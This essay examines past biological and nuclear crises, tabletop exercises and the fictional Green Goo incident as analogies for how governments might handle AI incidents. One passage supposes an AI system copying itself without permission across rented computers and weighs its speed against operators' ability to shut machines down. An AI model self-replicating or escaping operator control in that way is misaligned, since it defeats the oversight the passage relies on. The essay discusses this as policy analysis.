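# Past biological and nuclear crises, and the fictional Green Goo incident, as precedents for government responses to AI incidents

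## What makes a past crisis a useful analogy

Governments have handled few emergencies caused by advanced artificial intelligence. When an AI system's behaviour or use causes or nearly causes harm (an AI incident), officials and researchers tend to look to older technologies for guidance. Most of their examples come from nuclear power, nuclear weapons and biology, which have long records of accidents, secret programmes, research pauses and international agreements. Some people also reason from fiction, such as the Green Goo incident, an invented emergency in synthetic biology (the design and construction of organisms or biological parts not found in nature).

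The lessons a government facing a serious AI incident can draw from earlier emergencies with other technologies depend partly on what happened in those emergencies and partly on how carefully people reason from them. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate its entire population against a pandemic that never came, largely because a small outbreak resembled the start of the deadly 1918 pandemic.

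### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy compares a source case, here the past crisis, with a target case, the new situation. If the two share certain known features and the source case had a further one, the target case plausibly has that feature too, or something like it. As Easwaran points out in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, such arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones. People typically use them in fields, such as AI incidents, that they do not yet understand well enough to use stronger arguments.

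Counting likenesses and subtracting differences doesn't work as a way to judge an analogy, because a likeness may have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys exactly the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do too.

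The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. The features that the two cases share must be causally connected, in the past case, to the feature one wants to infer about the new one. For example, if a past accident spread because its operators hid it, then secrecy in a new accident is a relevant likeness.

Hesse's condition is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His argument was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and the attraction to points. But he ended it by calling for an experiment, which a government can seldom run during an emergency.

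A similarity between two cases can also count against the conclusion of an analogy. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. But because cold hinders life, the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago is a better candidate for life than Mars today, even though it was less like Antarctica.

The philosopher Paul Bartha reduces the assessment of an analogy to two requirements. The shared features must be clearly connected to the inferred one in the source case, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference to break it. English law illustrates this. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable when a woman fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, because she had had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle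 to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about the defects. The chance to inspect mattered more than the crane's physical resemblance to a lift.

Even a good analogy may support only a modest conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling an idea "plausible" can mean that it deserves investigation or that it has some degree of probability. An analogy may show that an idea deserves investigation without showing that it is likely.

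### How officials choose analogies, and how they could test them

*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a match between systems of relations, whether or not the things related look alike. People who know little about a subject often match the things themselves instead. For example, novice physics students group problems by the objects in them, such as inclined planes, while physicists group them by the principle that solves them (*The SAGE Encyclopedia of Lifespan Human Development*, 2018).

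In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions of 1965 to escalate the war in Vietnam, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found that leaders pick past cases that are recent or vivid to them and that resemble the present on the surface, then discount evidence against the match. The most influential analogy in 1965 was the Korean War, which was also fought in an Asian country divided between a communist north and a non-communist south. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had a weak government and faced an insurgency, but his colleagues kept the analogy. Khong also argued that such analogies shaped the decisions and were not just used to sell them afterwards. His detailed evidence comes from one government and one war, though it fits what psychologists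 have found about analogy in general.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, proposed a method for comparing past cases with the present. Officials first list what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, then list how each past case that comes to mind resembles it and differs from it. To check the presumptions, Neustadt and May added what they called Alexander's question: what new evidence would make you change your mind?

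The lists are useful mainly because they slow people down. They don't show which similarities matter, so one still needs to ask Hesse's and Bartha's question about causes. The swine flu case, which is also the source of Alexander's question, shows why both the lists and the question about causes are necessary.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill. On 4 February Private David Lewis left his sickbed for a five-mile night march, collapsed and died. Eight days later the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a swine-type influenza virus in samples from four recruits, including Lewis. The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, commissioned *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which reconstructs what followed.

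The chapter *The New Flu* gives four reasons for concern. The virus seemed to have spread from person to person. People under 50 probably had no specific antibodies to it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change. Scientists also linked a virus of this type to the 1918 pandemic, which was then estimated to have killed some 20 million people, including 500,000 in the United States. But a month of searching in New Jersey, at other army camps, across the states and abroad found no other outbreak spreading between people. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but only 13 men were known to have fallen sick, besides one who died.

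The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. *Sencer Decides*, a chapter on the decision, reports that most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but none argued for a number aloud. No one expected a literal repeat of 1918, since antibiotics would hold down the death rate. Russell Alexander, a public-health professor, asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but he got no answer. CDC staff had already dismissed stockpiling because a shot takes two weeks to protect someone, while flu makes people ill within days and air travel could carry it across the country in the meantime.

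On 13 March 1976, David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memorandum proposing to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $134 million. He wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and listed the virus's relation to the 1918 flu among his facts. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". According to Neustadt and Fineberg, Mathews treated spread and severity as one thing, turned a possibility into a certainty, and doubled the deaths of 1918 because the population had doubled. If spread and 1918-like severity were independent and each had a 2 percent chance, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500.

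President Gerald Ford announced the programme on television on 24 March. Two weeks later the World Health Organization, with consultants from 15 countries, reviewed the same outbreak and recommended more surveillance. It left countries that could make vaccine to decide for themselves.

Vaccination began late, on 1 October, after trouble over children's doses and insurers' refusal to cover the manufacturers. Sencer and Millar (2006) report in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that 45 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks, about a fifth of the 213 million Sencer had aimed for. No pandemic came, but doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in people who had had the shot. By 14 December the CDC knew of 54 cases, 30 of them in people whose symptoms began within a month after vaccination. Federal officials suspended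 the programme on 16 December, which in effect ended it.

The national follow-up, *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979), counted 1,098 cases over four months, 532 of them in recently vaccinated people. It estimated the added risk for adults at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. A 2003 review by the Institute of Medicine, which the CDC summarises in *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines*, found about the same rate. Among 45 million vaccinated people, that is a little over 400 extra cases. Few would have hesitated over a risk of that size in a real pandemic, but no pandemic came, so there was no benefit to weigh against it.

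Laid out in Hesse's columns, the comparison looked like this in March 1976:

| 1918 | Fort Dix, 1976 | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|
| Swine-type virus | Related virus, new to people under 50 | Little immunity if it spreads |
| Spread worldwide | Spread in one army camp | A pandemic is possible |
| Very high mortality, including young adults | One death, after a night march | Nothing firm about severity |
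| No antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia | Antibiotics available | Fewer deaths than in 1918 |

The similarity in the top row was the misleading one. It was real, and it supported the conclusion that most people would lack immunity. The inference from low immunity to a pandemic was weaker, because it rested on a handful of past pandemics. There was no basis for predicting a million deaths. No laboratory could test how dangerous the virus was, nobody had shown that the surface proteins had made the 1918 virus so lethal, and swine-type flu had been mild when people last caught it in the 1920s. When used to predict severity, the analogy therefore fails Bartha's requirement of a clear connection within the source case.

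The comparison with 1918 also made reassuring evidence easy to set aside. Sencer and Millar note that widespread outbreaks in 1918 came only in late summer, months after an early outbreak at an army post in Kansas. If 1976 followed the same pattern, a quiet spring did not mean the danger had passed, and little that anyone could observe before autumn would have counted against the comparison.

Sencer and Millar, who helped to run the programme, dispute part of this history. They write that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that Mathews's department raised fears of a repeat. A CDC official did say publicly in July that the parallel was inappropriate. But Sencer's own memorandum lists the 1918 deaths as its second fact, so Neustadt and Fineberg's account is more convincing on this point.

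The insiders' main defence is stronger. They argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that manufacturers had to act before farmers slaughtered the roosters needed to produce fertilised eggs for the vaccine. Making the vaccine was a sensible precaution at odds of 2 to 20 percent, but that did not settle whether to inject it. In their chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have decided the two matters separately and tied mass vaccination to a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. State officials who had doubted the programme later claimed that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. Nobody tested that claim, and two months is a long time in a fast pandemic, so the CDC had reason to worry about delay. But the comparison with 1918 was only strong enough to justify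 preparing, not vaccinating everyone without waiting for a further sign.

### Terms, and what each kind of evidence can establish

Fort Dix was a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that might move governments to act. It is harder to say whether it was also a near miss, an event that could have caused a disaster but did not, because nobody knows whether the virus could have spread widely. Many claimed near misses depend on a similar judgement about what might have happened.

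The suspension of 16 December was a moratorium, an agreed or ordered pause in a kind of work, with or without an end date. In February 1976 officials first agreed to keep the Fort Dix finding quiet, then announced it five days later because they feared leaks. A notification duty, which is an obligation to tell other states, an authority or the public about an incident within a set time, would have taken that choice away. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. It played no part in 1976 but matters a great deal in arms control.

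Several kinds of evidence can inform responses to AI incidents, and some support stronger conclusions than others. Fiction can show that a chain of events is conceivable and expose an unnoticed assumption, but it cannot show that a response works, because the writer decides how the story ends. An exercise with real officials shows how they respond to a scripted crisis and which powers or telephone numbers they lack, but its designers still write the script. A case history can establish what happened once and, where the records are good, why. Comparing several cases gives some check on whether the same cause operates elsewhere, though much depends on which cases the researcher picks. Observing current AI incidents requires no analogy, but the record is short and many of the early accounts come from the companies involved.

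## The Green Goo incident and what fiction can contribute

The Green Goo incident is fictional, but its source is uncertain. The most likely source is *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022), a book on climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI by a Vanderbilt University historian, who illustrates his argument with eleven short invented stories. Bess's *Introduction* (2022) doesn't mention the incident. Neither does *Scared Yet?*, Michael Ray Taylor's review for the Tennessee books website Chapter 16, which names five of the stories. The incident could come from one of the other six or from somewhere else.

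Without a source for the incident, readers can't assess its plot or learn from any government response it depicts. Anyone who cites it to support a policy should be able to say who wrote it and what happens in it. The history of the idea behind the name can still be traced, and Bess's known stories are a fair test of what a fictional emergency can contribute.

### Bess's stories and proposals

"How Jim and Evelyn's Virus Accidentally Killed Half the World" takes place in 2029. According to the Chapter 16 review, two high-school students who hope to get into Stanford build a virus in a garage, using off-the-shelf equipment and bits of DNA from the 1918 flu. An earthquake knocks a machine off its table and the virus escapes. It infects billions of people before the first symptoms appear, then kills most of its victims within five days. More than 100 pages later, Bess retells the story, setting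 it in 2054, and this time eight safeguards stop the students. The safeguards come from three decades of internationally enforced rules on engineering cells.

Bess wrote both endings, so comparing them can't show that the safeguards would work. But the second story turns a general call for oversight into eight measures that a reader can question one by one. For example, would they catch a student who ordered the DNA in small pieces from several suppliers?

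Bess calls the stories "educated guesses" meant to make the discussion more concrete. Some of his other guesses have held up poorly. In 2022, for example, he expected that job losses would probably be the worst harm from AI over the next decade or two, which already looks too mild after the AI incidents of 2026.

Bess's main argument is that competition between states defeats every sensible plan for controlling dangerous technologies. In the near term he wants government oversight of synthetic biology, research on AI safety, better preparation for pandemics and treaties against destabilising weapons. For the late 21st century, *Taking the United Nations Up a Notch* (Bess, 2022) proposes an elected World Parliament, a more representative Security Council and a standing UN army that could respond quickly to a crisis. By 2150 the UN would coordinate military security, climate policy and dangerous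 technologies, while national governments ran most other things. The Security Council would have no veto, larger and richer countries would have more votes, and the UN could use sanctions or force against states that cheated.

Most people would call this utopian. Bess replies that large changes can come in small steps, and that the countries of Western Europe went from the ruins of a world war to the Maastricht Treaty in about four decades. That is a fair answer to the claim that such change is impossible, but it is weaker as an analogy, because the European countries that integrated were democracies under American military protection, and a reformed UN would have to include dictatorships and rival nuclear powers. Bess sees the problem and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted limited inspections of each other's military sites, though that is a much smaller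 concession than giving up a veto.

These proposals would also be hard to use in an emergency, because institutions that take decades to build can help with a crisis that lasts weeks only if they exist before it starts. In the second Jim and Evelyn story they already exist, and the story doesn't explain how rival governments came to agree on them.

### From gray goo to green goo

"Green goo" is a variation on "gray goo", which the engineer K. Eric Drexler made famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He warned that tough artificial bacteria could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

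In 2004 Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo." In a paper that year, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need machines that copy themselves in the wild. A fixed factory could do the work, and it couldn't replicate out of control. Someone would have to design gray goo on purpose, and they thought that other deliberate misuse, such as new weapons, deserved more attention. Bess reports that the experts who examined the scenario dismissed it as extremely improbable or impossible.

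In 2003 ETC Group, which campaigns against risky new technologies, used the phrase "green goo" for a danger it considered more likely, that of engineered living things, or hybrids of living and artificial parts, escaping control. The computer scientist Nick Szabo also used it as the title of an essay.

Green goo is harder to dismiss than gray goo because bacteria already copy themselves, while nobody has built a free-living machine that can. The Harvard biologist George Church, one of the founders of synthetic biology, considers the field potentially more dangerous than chemical or nuclear weapons because organisms multiply, spread and evolve on their own. *Pandemics, Natural or Bioengineered* (2022), Bess's chapter on engineered organisms, names secret military research and unregulated amateurs as particular worries.

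The best argument against green goo is that microbes have competed for billions of years, and none has turned the rest of the living world into copies of itself. An engineered microbe would have to beat rivals that survived that competition, and it would often be at a disadvantage because it uses energy to make fuel or medicine for humans instead of to grow. But evolution builds on what already exists, so it may never have reached some very successful designs. The example that worries scientists most is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules.

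The blog post *green goo republished* extends a familiar worry about engineered viruses to any attempt to make organisms fitter, especially plans to release such organisms to change ecosystems worldwide. It makes an exception for gene drives (genetic changes that pass to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring) aimed at particular mosquito species, because they spread slowly compared with germs, sequencing can detect them, and a counter-drive can reverse them. Before anyone releases an organism, it makes sense to ask how fast it would spread, whether anyone would notice, and whether anyone could undo it.

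The author never wants to see a synthetic Azolla event. Azolla, a small floating fern, repeatedly covered parts of the Arctic Ocean about 49 million years ago, when the ocean had fresh water at its surface. It may have removed enough carbon dioxide from the air to help cool the planet. But this required an almost enclosed sea and took something like 800,000 years, which is too slow to be an emergency.

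### How much time a response would have

Exponential growth is what makes either kind of goo frightening, and it is easy to work out. Suppose 1 kg of an engineered organism escapes and doubles every 1.5 days, which is close to the rate of the fastest duckweeds in good conditions. If nothing slows it down, its mass in kilograms after t days is

M = 2^(t/1.5)

Ten doublings multiply the mass by 1,024, so it grows about a thousandfold every 15 days. The time left for a response depends on how much of the organism there is when someone finds it:

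| Mass when found | Day | Days left until a billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0 | 60 |
| 1 tonne | 15 | 45 |
| 1,000 tonnes | 30 | 30 |
| 1 million tonnes | 45 | 15 |

Forty-five days is not long for a government to respond. In 1976 the US government took 41 days to go from discovering swine flu at Fort Dix to President Ford's announcement of a vaccination programme, and more than six months after that to give the first injections. Partial success doesn't help much, because destroying 90 percent of the organism at any point in the table delays its growth by only about five days. Halving the doubling time halves every number in the last column.

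Real organisms don't follow this curve for long. Bess gives the example of bacteria in a dish, which can only grow as far as their nutrients allow. Anything that lives on sunlight is soon limited by shade too, because the top layer blocks light from the layers beneath it. A dense floating mat weighs very roughly 1 kg per square metre, so a billion tonnes of it would need about a million square kilometres of water, roughly the area of Egypt.

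The organism's growth would also be limited by how fast it could spread. If the mat expanded outward from one point by 1 km a day, it would cover about 11,000 square kilometres on day 60 and weigh 11 million tonnes, around 1 percent of what the formula predicts. Wind, currents and ships could carry fragments further and start new mats, which would restore some of the exponential growth. But much open water is short of nitrogen, phosphorus or iron, and animals and viruses tend to exploit an abundant new organism, though that may take years.

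Water hyacinth is a real example of how an organism can do serious damage without coming close to taking over. This South American plant reached Lake Victoria in the late 1980s without the insects that eat it at home. At its peak in the late 1990s it covered well under 1 percent of the lake, mostly in sheltered bays, but it blocked harbours and kept fishing boats ashore. Introduced weevils and bad weather then cut it back.

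Machines that ate the biosphere would also face physical limits, because they would give off heat. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated in a 2000 paper that if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months to finish. Faster machines would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner.

These limits don't remove the difficulty for whoever has to decide in the first few weeks. The simplest equation for growth with a ceiling is

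dM/dt = rM(1 − M/K)

where r is the initial growth rate and K is the largest mass that the surroundings can support. While M is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1 and the growth looks exponential. At 1 tonne, an organism that will stop at a million tonnes grows about a millionth more slowly than one that will reach a billion. Nobody could tell the two apart by measuring their growth. Officials would need to find out what the organism feeds on, what feeds on it and how it travels.

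The same calculation would apply to an AI system that copied itself without permission, but with different numbers. Copying software can take minutes, so the doubling time could be far shorter than that of any plant. The supply of suitable computers and the money to rent them would limit its growth. A fairly small number of companies own most of the powerful computers and can switch them off, whereas no one has that kind of control over a lake. How much time a government would have depends on whether the faster copying or the ability to switch off computers matters more, which can't be determined from the biological example.

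People sometimes present green goo as something that nearly happened. In 2001 the soil biologist Elaine Ingham testified to a New Zealand commission about *Klebsiella planticola*, a common bacterium that researchers had altered to turn crop waste into alcohol. Activist groups then spread the claim that the altered bacterium would have killed every plant on land. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Did you hear the story about the GMO* (2025), the scientists Christian Walter, Michael Berridge and David Tribe wrote a rebuttal of her testimony.

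The Genetic Literacy Project favours biotechnology and openly scorns its opponents, but it is right to reject the claim. In the experiment behind the story, wheat died in laboratory containers of sandy soil to which researchers had added the bacterium. That was a good reason to be careful with it. But to kill all land plants, the bacterium would also have had to outlast its wild competitors, spread to every kind of soil and make enough alcohol in each. The experiment tested none of this, so the incident should not count as a near miss.

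### Stories that reached presidents

In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications. Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war.

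This case went fairly well because Reagan didn't treat the film as evidence. He asked a question, and people with access to the real systems answered it. The film's writers were also better informed than most, because they had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had been warning since 1967 that outsiders could get into networked computers. Specialists already knew about the risk, and the film brought it to the attention of someone with the power to act.

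The film did not help officials design the policy. NSDD-145 gave the National Security Agency, a military intelligence service, a role in protecting civilian as well as military computers. Many in Congress disliked that, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 assigned responsibility for most civilian government systems to a civilian agency.

President Bill Clinton had a similar experience with *The Cobra Event* (1997), a novel by Richard Preston about a terrorist who attacks New York with an engineered virus. Clinton asked officials and scientists how plausible the plot was, and in April 1998 he met a group of outside experts to discuss biological weapons. By June he was asking Congress for roughly $300 million more to prepare for such attacks.

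It is hard to say how much of that was due to the novel. Clinton's advisers already had reasons to want the money. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and UN inspectors had uncovered a biological weapons programme in Iraq. The novel probably affected how urgently Clinton treated the subject, but the spending might well have happened anyway.

Both examples also have a selection problem, since people retell them because a policy followed. Nobody keeps a list of the films that frightened a president and led to nothing, or to wasted money. The two cases show that fiction can get a leader's attention, but they are little evidence of how often it directs that attention to the right problems.

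Officials sometimes seek out fiction too. The Atlantic Council's *Art of Future Warfare Project* (2015) published a collection of war stories with a contribution signed by General Martin Dempsey, who had just finished his term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In one story, a pilot in orbit tries to outrun a missile fired by a fictional African Confederation. Dempsey's involvement is good evidence that a senior officer thought such stories were worth reading, but not that any of them changed a military plan.

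### Questions and answers

In a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the standard objection to this use of fiction. Authors choose events to make a good story, so the events aren't evidence of what is likely to happen. A storyteller also has to pick one outcome and describe it in detail, whereas a careful forecaster would assign probabilities to many. People who say they don't take *The Terminator* literally may still let it determine which futures they discuss.

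Added detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break would follow. The second group gave a higher probability, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the scenario easier to believe. A well-written story about an escaped organism gives readers many such reasons to believe its events could happen.

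Yudkowsky is right about probabilities. No account of the Green Goo incident could show that such an incident is likely. The story that Bess calls "The UN Army Neutralizes a Genocide" likewise gives no reason to think that a UN army could neutralize a genocide.

But stories can help people work out which questions to ask, which is a separate job from answering them. The National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026) includes invented scenarios that a planning committee used in this way to start discussion at a series of expert workshops. The Rathenau Instituut's *Future scenarios synthetic biology* (2019) contains a good example of the issues a scenario can raise. In it, developers test an imaginary product called FertiBac in small field trials, then in large ones, then on a remote island off the Scottish coast. Each wider release requires evidence from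 the earlier ones that the product is completely safe. Meanwhile, a public consultation across Europe excludes anyone with a financial interest in the product.

The story spells out a sensible-sounding procedure, which makes its gaps easier to see. The procedure doesn't specify what evidence could ever show complete safety, or who has the authority to stop the programme if the evidence is unclear. The island is also an odd choice, because an organism that multiplies might leave it on a bird or a boat while people were still studying the results. AI companies that release a system in stages face a similar problem. A company can withdraw a system that runs only on its own computers, but it can't get the files back once it has published them for download.

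The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, shows how to handle such a question once someone has raised it. As Bess recounts, the physicist Edward Teller asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could make the nitrogen in the air react and set the atmosphere on fire. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to tell his superior. Hans Bethe did the calculation and found it incredibly unlikely, and Teller and Emil Konopinski later examined the question in detail and ruled it out. On the evening before the first test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. James Conant, one of the project's overseers, was so stunned by the flash that he briefly thought it had. Bethe said afterwards that he had never worried about this during the test.

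Bethe could settle the matter by calculation because physicists understood nitrogen nuclei well enough. Ecologists can't calculate in the same way whether a new organism will spread, and researchers can't yet derive from theory how an AI system will behave in a situation new to it. Answering such questions requires tests and evidence from real accidents in which something similar escaped.

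## Crisis exercises with officials

Crisis exercises test people by giving experienced officials roles in an invented emergency and recording what they decide. The emergency is fictional, like the Green Goo incident, but the officials' disagreements are real.

### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a crisis without moving real troops or vaccine. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* describes the basic form, in which a facilitator presents a scenario and asks each team how it would respond. The organisers first decide what they want to learn and write a scenario around it. They give each player a role, such as health secretary, and brief the group. During the exercise, they introduce news at set moments. These "injects" force the group to make decisions before it feels ready. Afterwards, everyone discusses what went wrong.

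*Dark Winter*, a 2001 exercise by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, gave players the news through briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video clips. According to *Shining Light on Dark Winter*, the controllers also changed later events to fit the players' decisions where they could.

Brian Donohue, a security researcher whom Hurley interviewed, complains that many organisers have no clear aim and end up playing a kind of Dungeons & Dragons with no measurable outcome.

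### Biological exercises

The Dark Winter exercise took place in June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. *Dark Winter*, the organisers' account from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists the former senior officials who played the National Security Council, the president's main advisers on security crises. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself, and working journalists questioned Nunn at a mock press conference.

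The council had met to discuss several foreign crises when the health secretary reported a case of smallpox in Oklahoma City. More cases appeared in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Someone had apparently released the virus at least nine days earlier, so infected people had already travelled. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine for a country of 280 million people. They argued over who should get it, whether Washington or the states could impose quarantine, and how to respond militarily to an attacker they couldn't identify. Within 13 days of game time, smallpox had reached 25 states and 15 other countries. The organisers concluded that hospitals and vaccine makers had no spare capacity and that levels of government worked badly together.

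The size of the disaster depended heavily on the designers' assumption that each patient would infect ten others. At that rate, 3,000 infections in the first attack become 3 million three generations later (3,000 × 10³). Later in 2001, the epidemiologists Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated from historical outbreaks that the true figure was between 3.5 and 6. If each patient infects four others, the same calculation gives 192,000 infections. That would still be a national emergency, but 12 million doses of vaccine might well contain it.

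History News Network reports that the government committed to a national supply of smallpox vaccine soon afterwards, and that Congress passed a pandemic preparedness law in 2006. It is unclear how much of this came from the exercise. The CDC had already ordered 40 million doses, and the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 gave Congress a real attack to respond to. Tom Inglesby, one of the designers, credits the attacks as well as the exercises. Lakoff points out in *Unprepared* that advocates of biodefence developed the exercise as part of an effort to convince officials of the threat, so its designers weren't neutral about what the players would learn.

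As in 1976, people still had to decide whether to use a vaccine once it was available. When the government offered smallpox vaccine to about 500,000 health workers in 2003, only around 40,000 took it.

Clade X followed in May 2018. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) reports that ten players again formed a National Security Council, with Margaret Hamburg as health secretary, the part she had played in Dark Winter. They responded to an engineered virus that was only moderately contagious and moderately lethal. HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* reported that the virus still killed that many in the exercise. Beth Cameron, a former White House biosecurity official who watched, said many questions remained unanswered even though the players had decades of experience.

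The centre made six recommendations. The first was to become able to produce vaccines and drugs for a new pathogen within months. Vaccine makers managed that in 2020, mainly because of years of earlier research and enormous spending once the pandemic began. Another was to keep the national security community ready for epidemics, but that same month the White House broke up the National Security Council's directorate for global health security. *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that CSIS later ran a version of the exercise with a group that included three members of Congress.

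The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, has run exercises with the Munich Security Conference since 2019. In March 2021, 19 senior leaders and experts met online to discuss a scenario in which terrorists released an engineered strain of monkeypox in the fictional country of Brinia, eventually killing about 270 million people. One fictional country acted early and did well, while another played down the virus and suffered far more. NTI wrote both outcomes, as Bess did in his two virus stories, so the contrast isn't evidence that acting early works.

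NTI's report recommended that countries agree in advance on triggers for early action. It also called for a better international system for investigating where outbreaks come from, a fund for pandemic preparedness, and a new body to reduce the risks of biotechnology. Many others had also called for a pandemic fund, and the World Bank set one up in 2022. NTI launched the biotechnology body itself in 2024.

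### Event 201 and COVID-19

Johns Hopkins, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation hosted Event 201 in New York on 18 October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of COVID-19. As Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts* describes it, 15 leaders from business, government, civil society and public health formed a "Pandemic Emergency Board" and advised on a new coronavirus called CAPS. They discussed medical supplies, trade and travel, the economy, and communication with the public.

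The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners published seven recommendations on 17 January 2020. By then the real virus was already spreading, so governments had no time to adopt them. But the exercise can be compared with what happened next:

| | Event 201 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 65 million in 18 months | About 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate |
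| Vaccine | None in the first year | First authorisations for general use in December 2020 |
| Travel and trade | Advice to keep both moving | Travel restrictions in nearly every country |
| Medical supplies | Advice to enlarge international stockpiles | Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine |
| False information | Advice to prepare for it | Widespread, including claims that Event 201 had planned the pandemic |

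The board identified the right problems, but most of them would arise in any severe pandemic. The designers were too pessimistic about vaccines, which changed the course of the real pandemic. None of the seven recommendations dealt with closing schools or ordering people to stay at home, two of the hardest decisions governments faced in 2020. SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses were dangerous, so the choice of a coronavirus was less prophetic than it looked.

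By a similar coincidence, NTI's scenario set its fictional monkeypox attack in May 2022, the month a real outbreak began to spread internationally. By the end of 2023, the World Health Organization had confirmed fewer than 200 deaths from that outbreak, compared with hundreds of millions in the scenario.

### Proud Prophet

In June 1983, the same month President Reagan asked General Vessey about *WarGames*, the Pentagon ran a secret war game called Proud Prophet. The fullest public account is in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) by Paul Bracken, a political scientist who took part. He writes that Vessey and the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, secretly made the American decisions themselves, and that the game used actual war plans. The American side tried limited nuclear strikes, hoping to persuade the Soviet Union to stop. The Soviet team hit back harder, and the exchange grew until half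 a billion people had died and at least as many more were likely to die from radiation and hunger.

Bracken credits the game with ending loose talk of limited nuclear war and getting several strategies dropped. The Pentagon has since released its own heavily redacted report, which confirms that the game took place, but the public record doesn't show whether the game changed policy. Reagan did soften his language about the Soviet Union from January 1984, but he had other reasons, including a war scare the previous November and his horror of nuclear weapons. Americans played the Soviet side, so its moves reflected what American experts thought Moscow would do.

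One game is also a small sample. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of other Cold War games in 2018 and found that American players were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

Exercises can themselves be dangerous. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts how, on 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly sent a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North America's air defences. American fighter aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes.

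### The AI exercises

The US government held its first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. According to HSToday's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours working through a simulated attack involving an AI system. The organisers didn't say what the incident was, which is standard practice according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The exercise contributed to the government's January 2025 playbook for sharing information about AI incidents.

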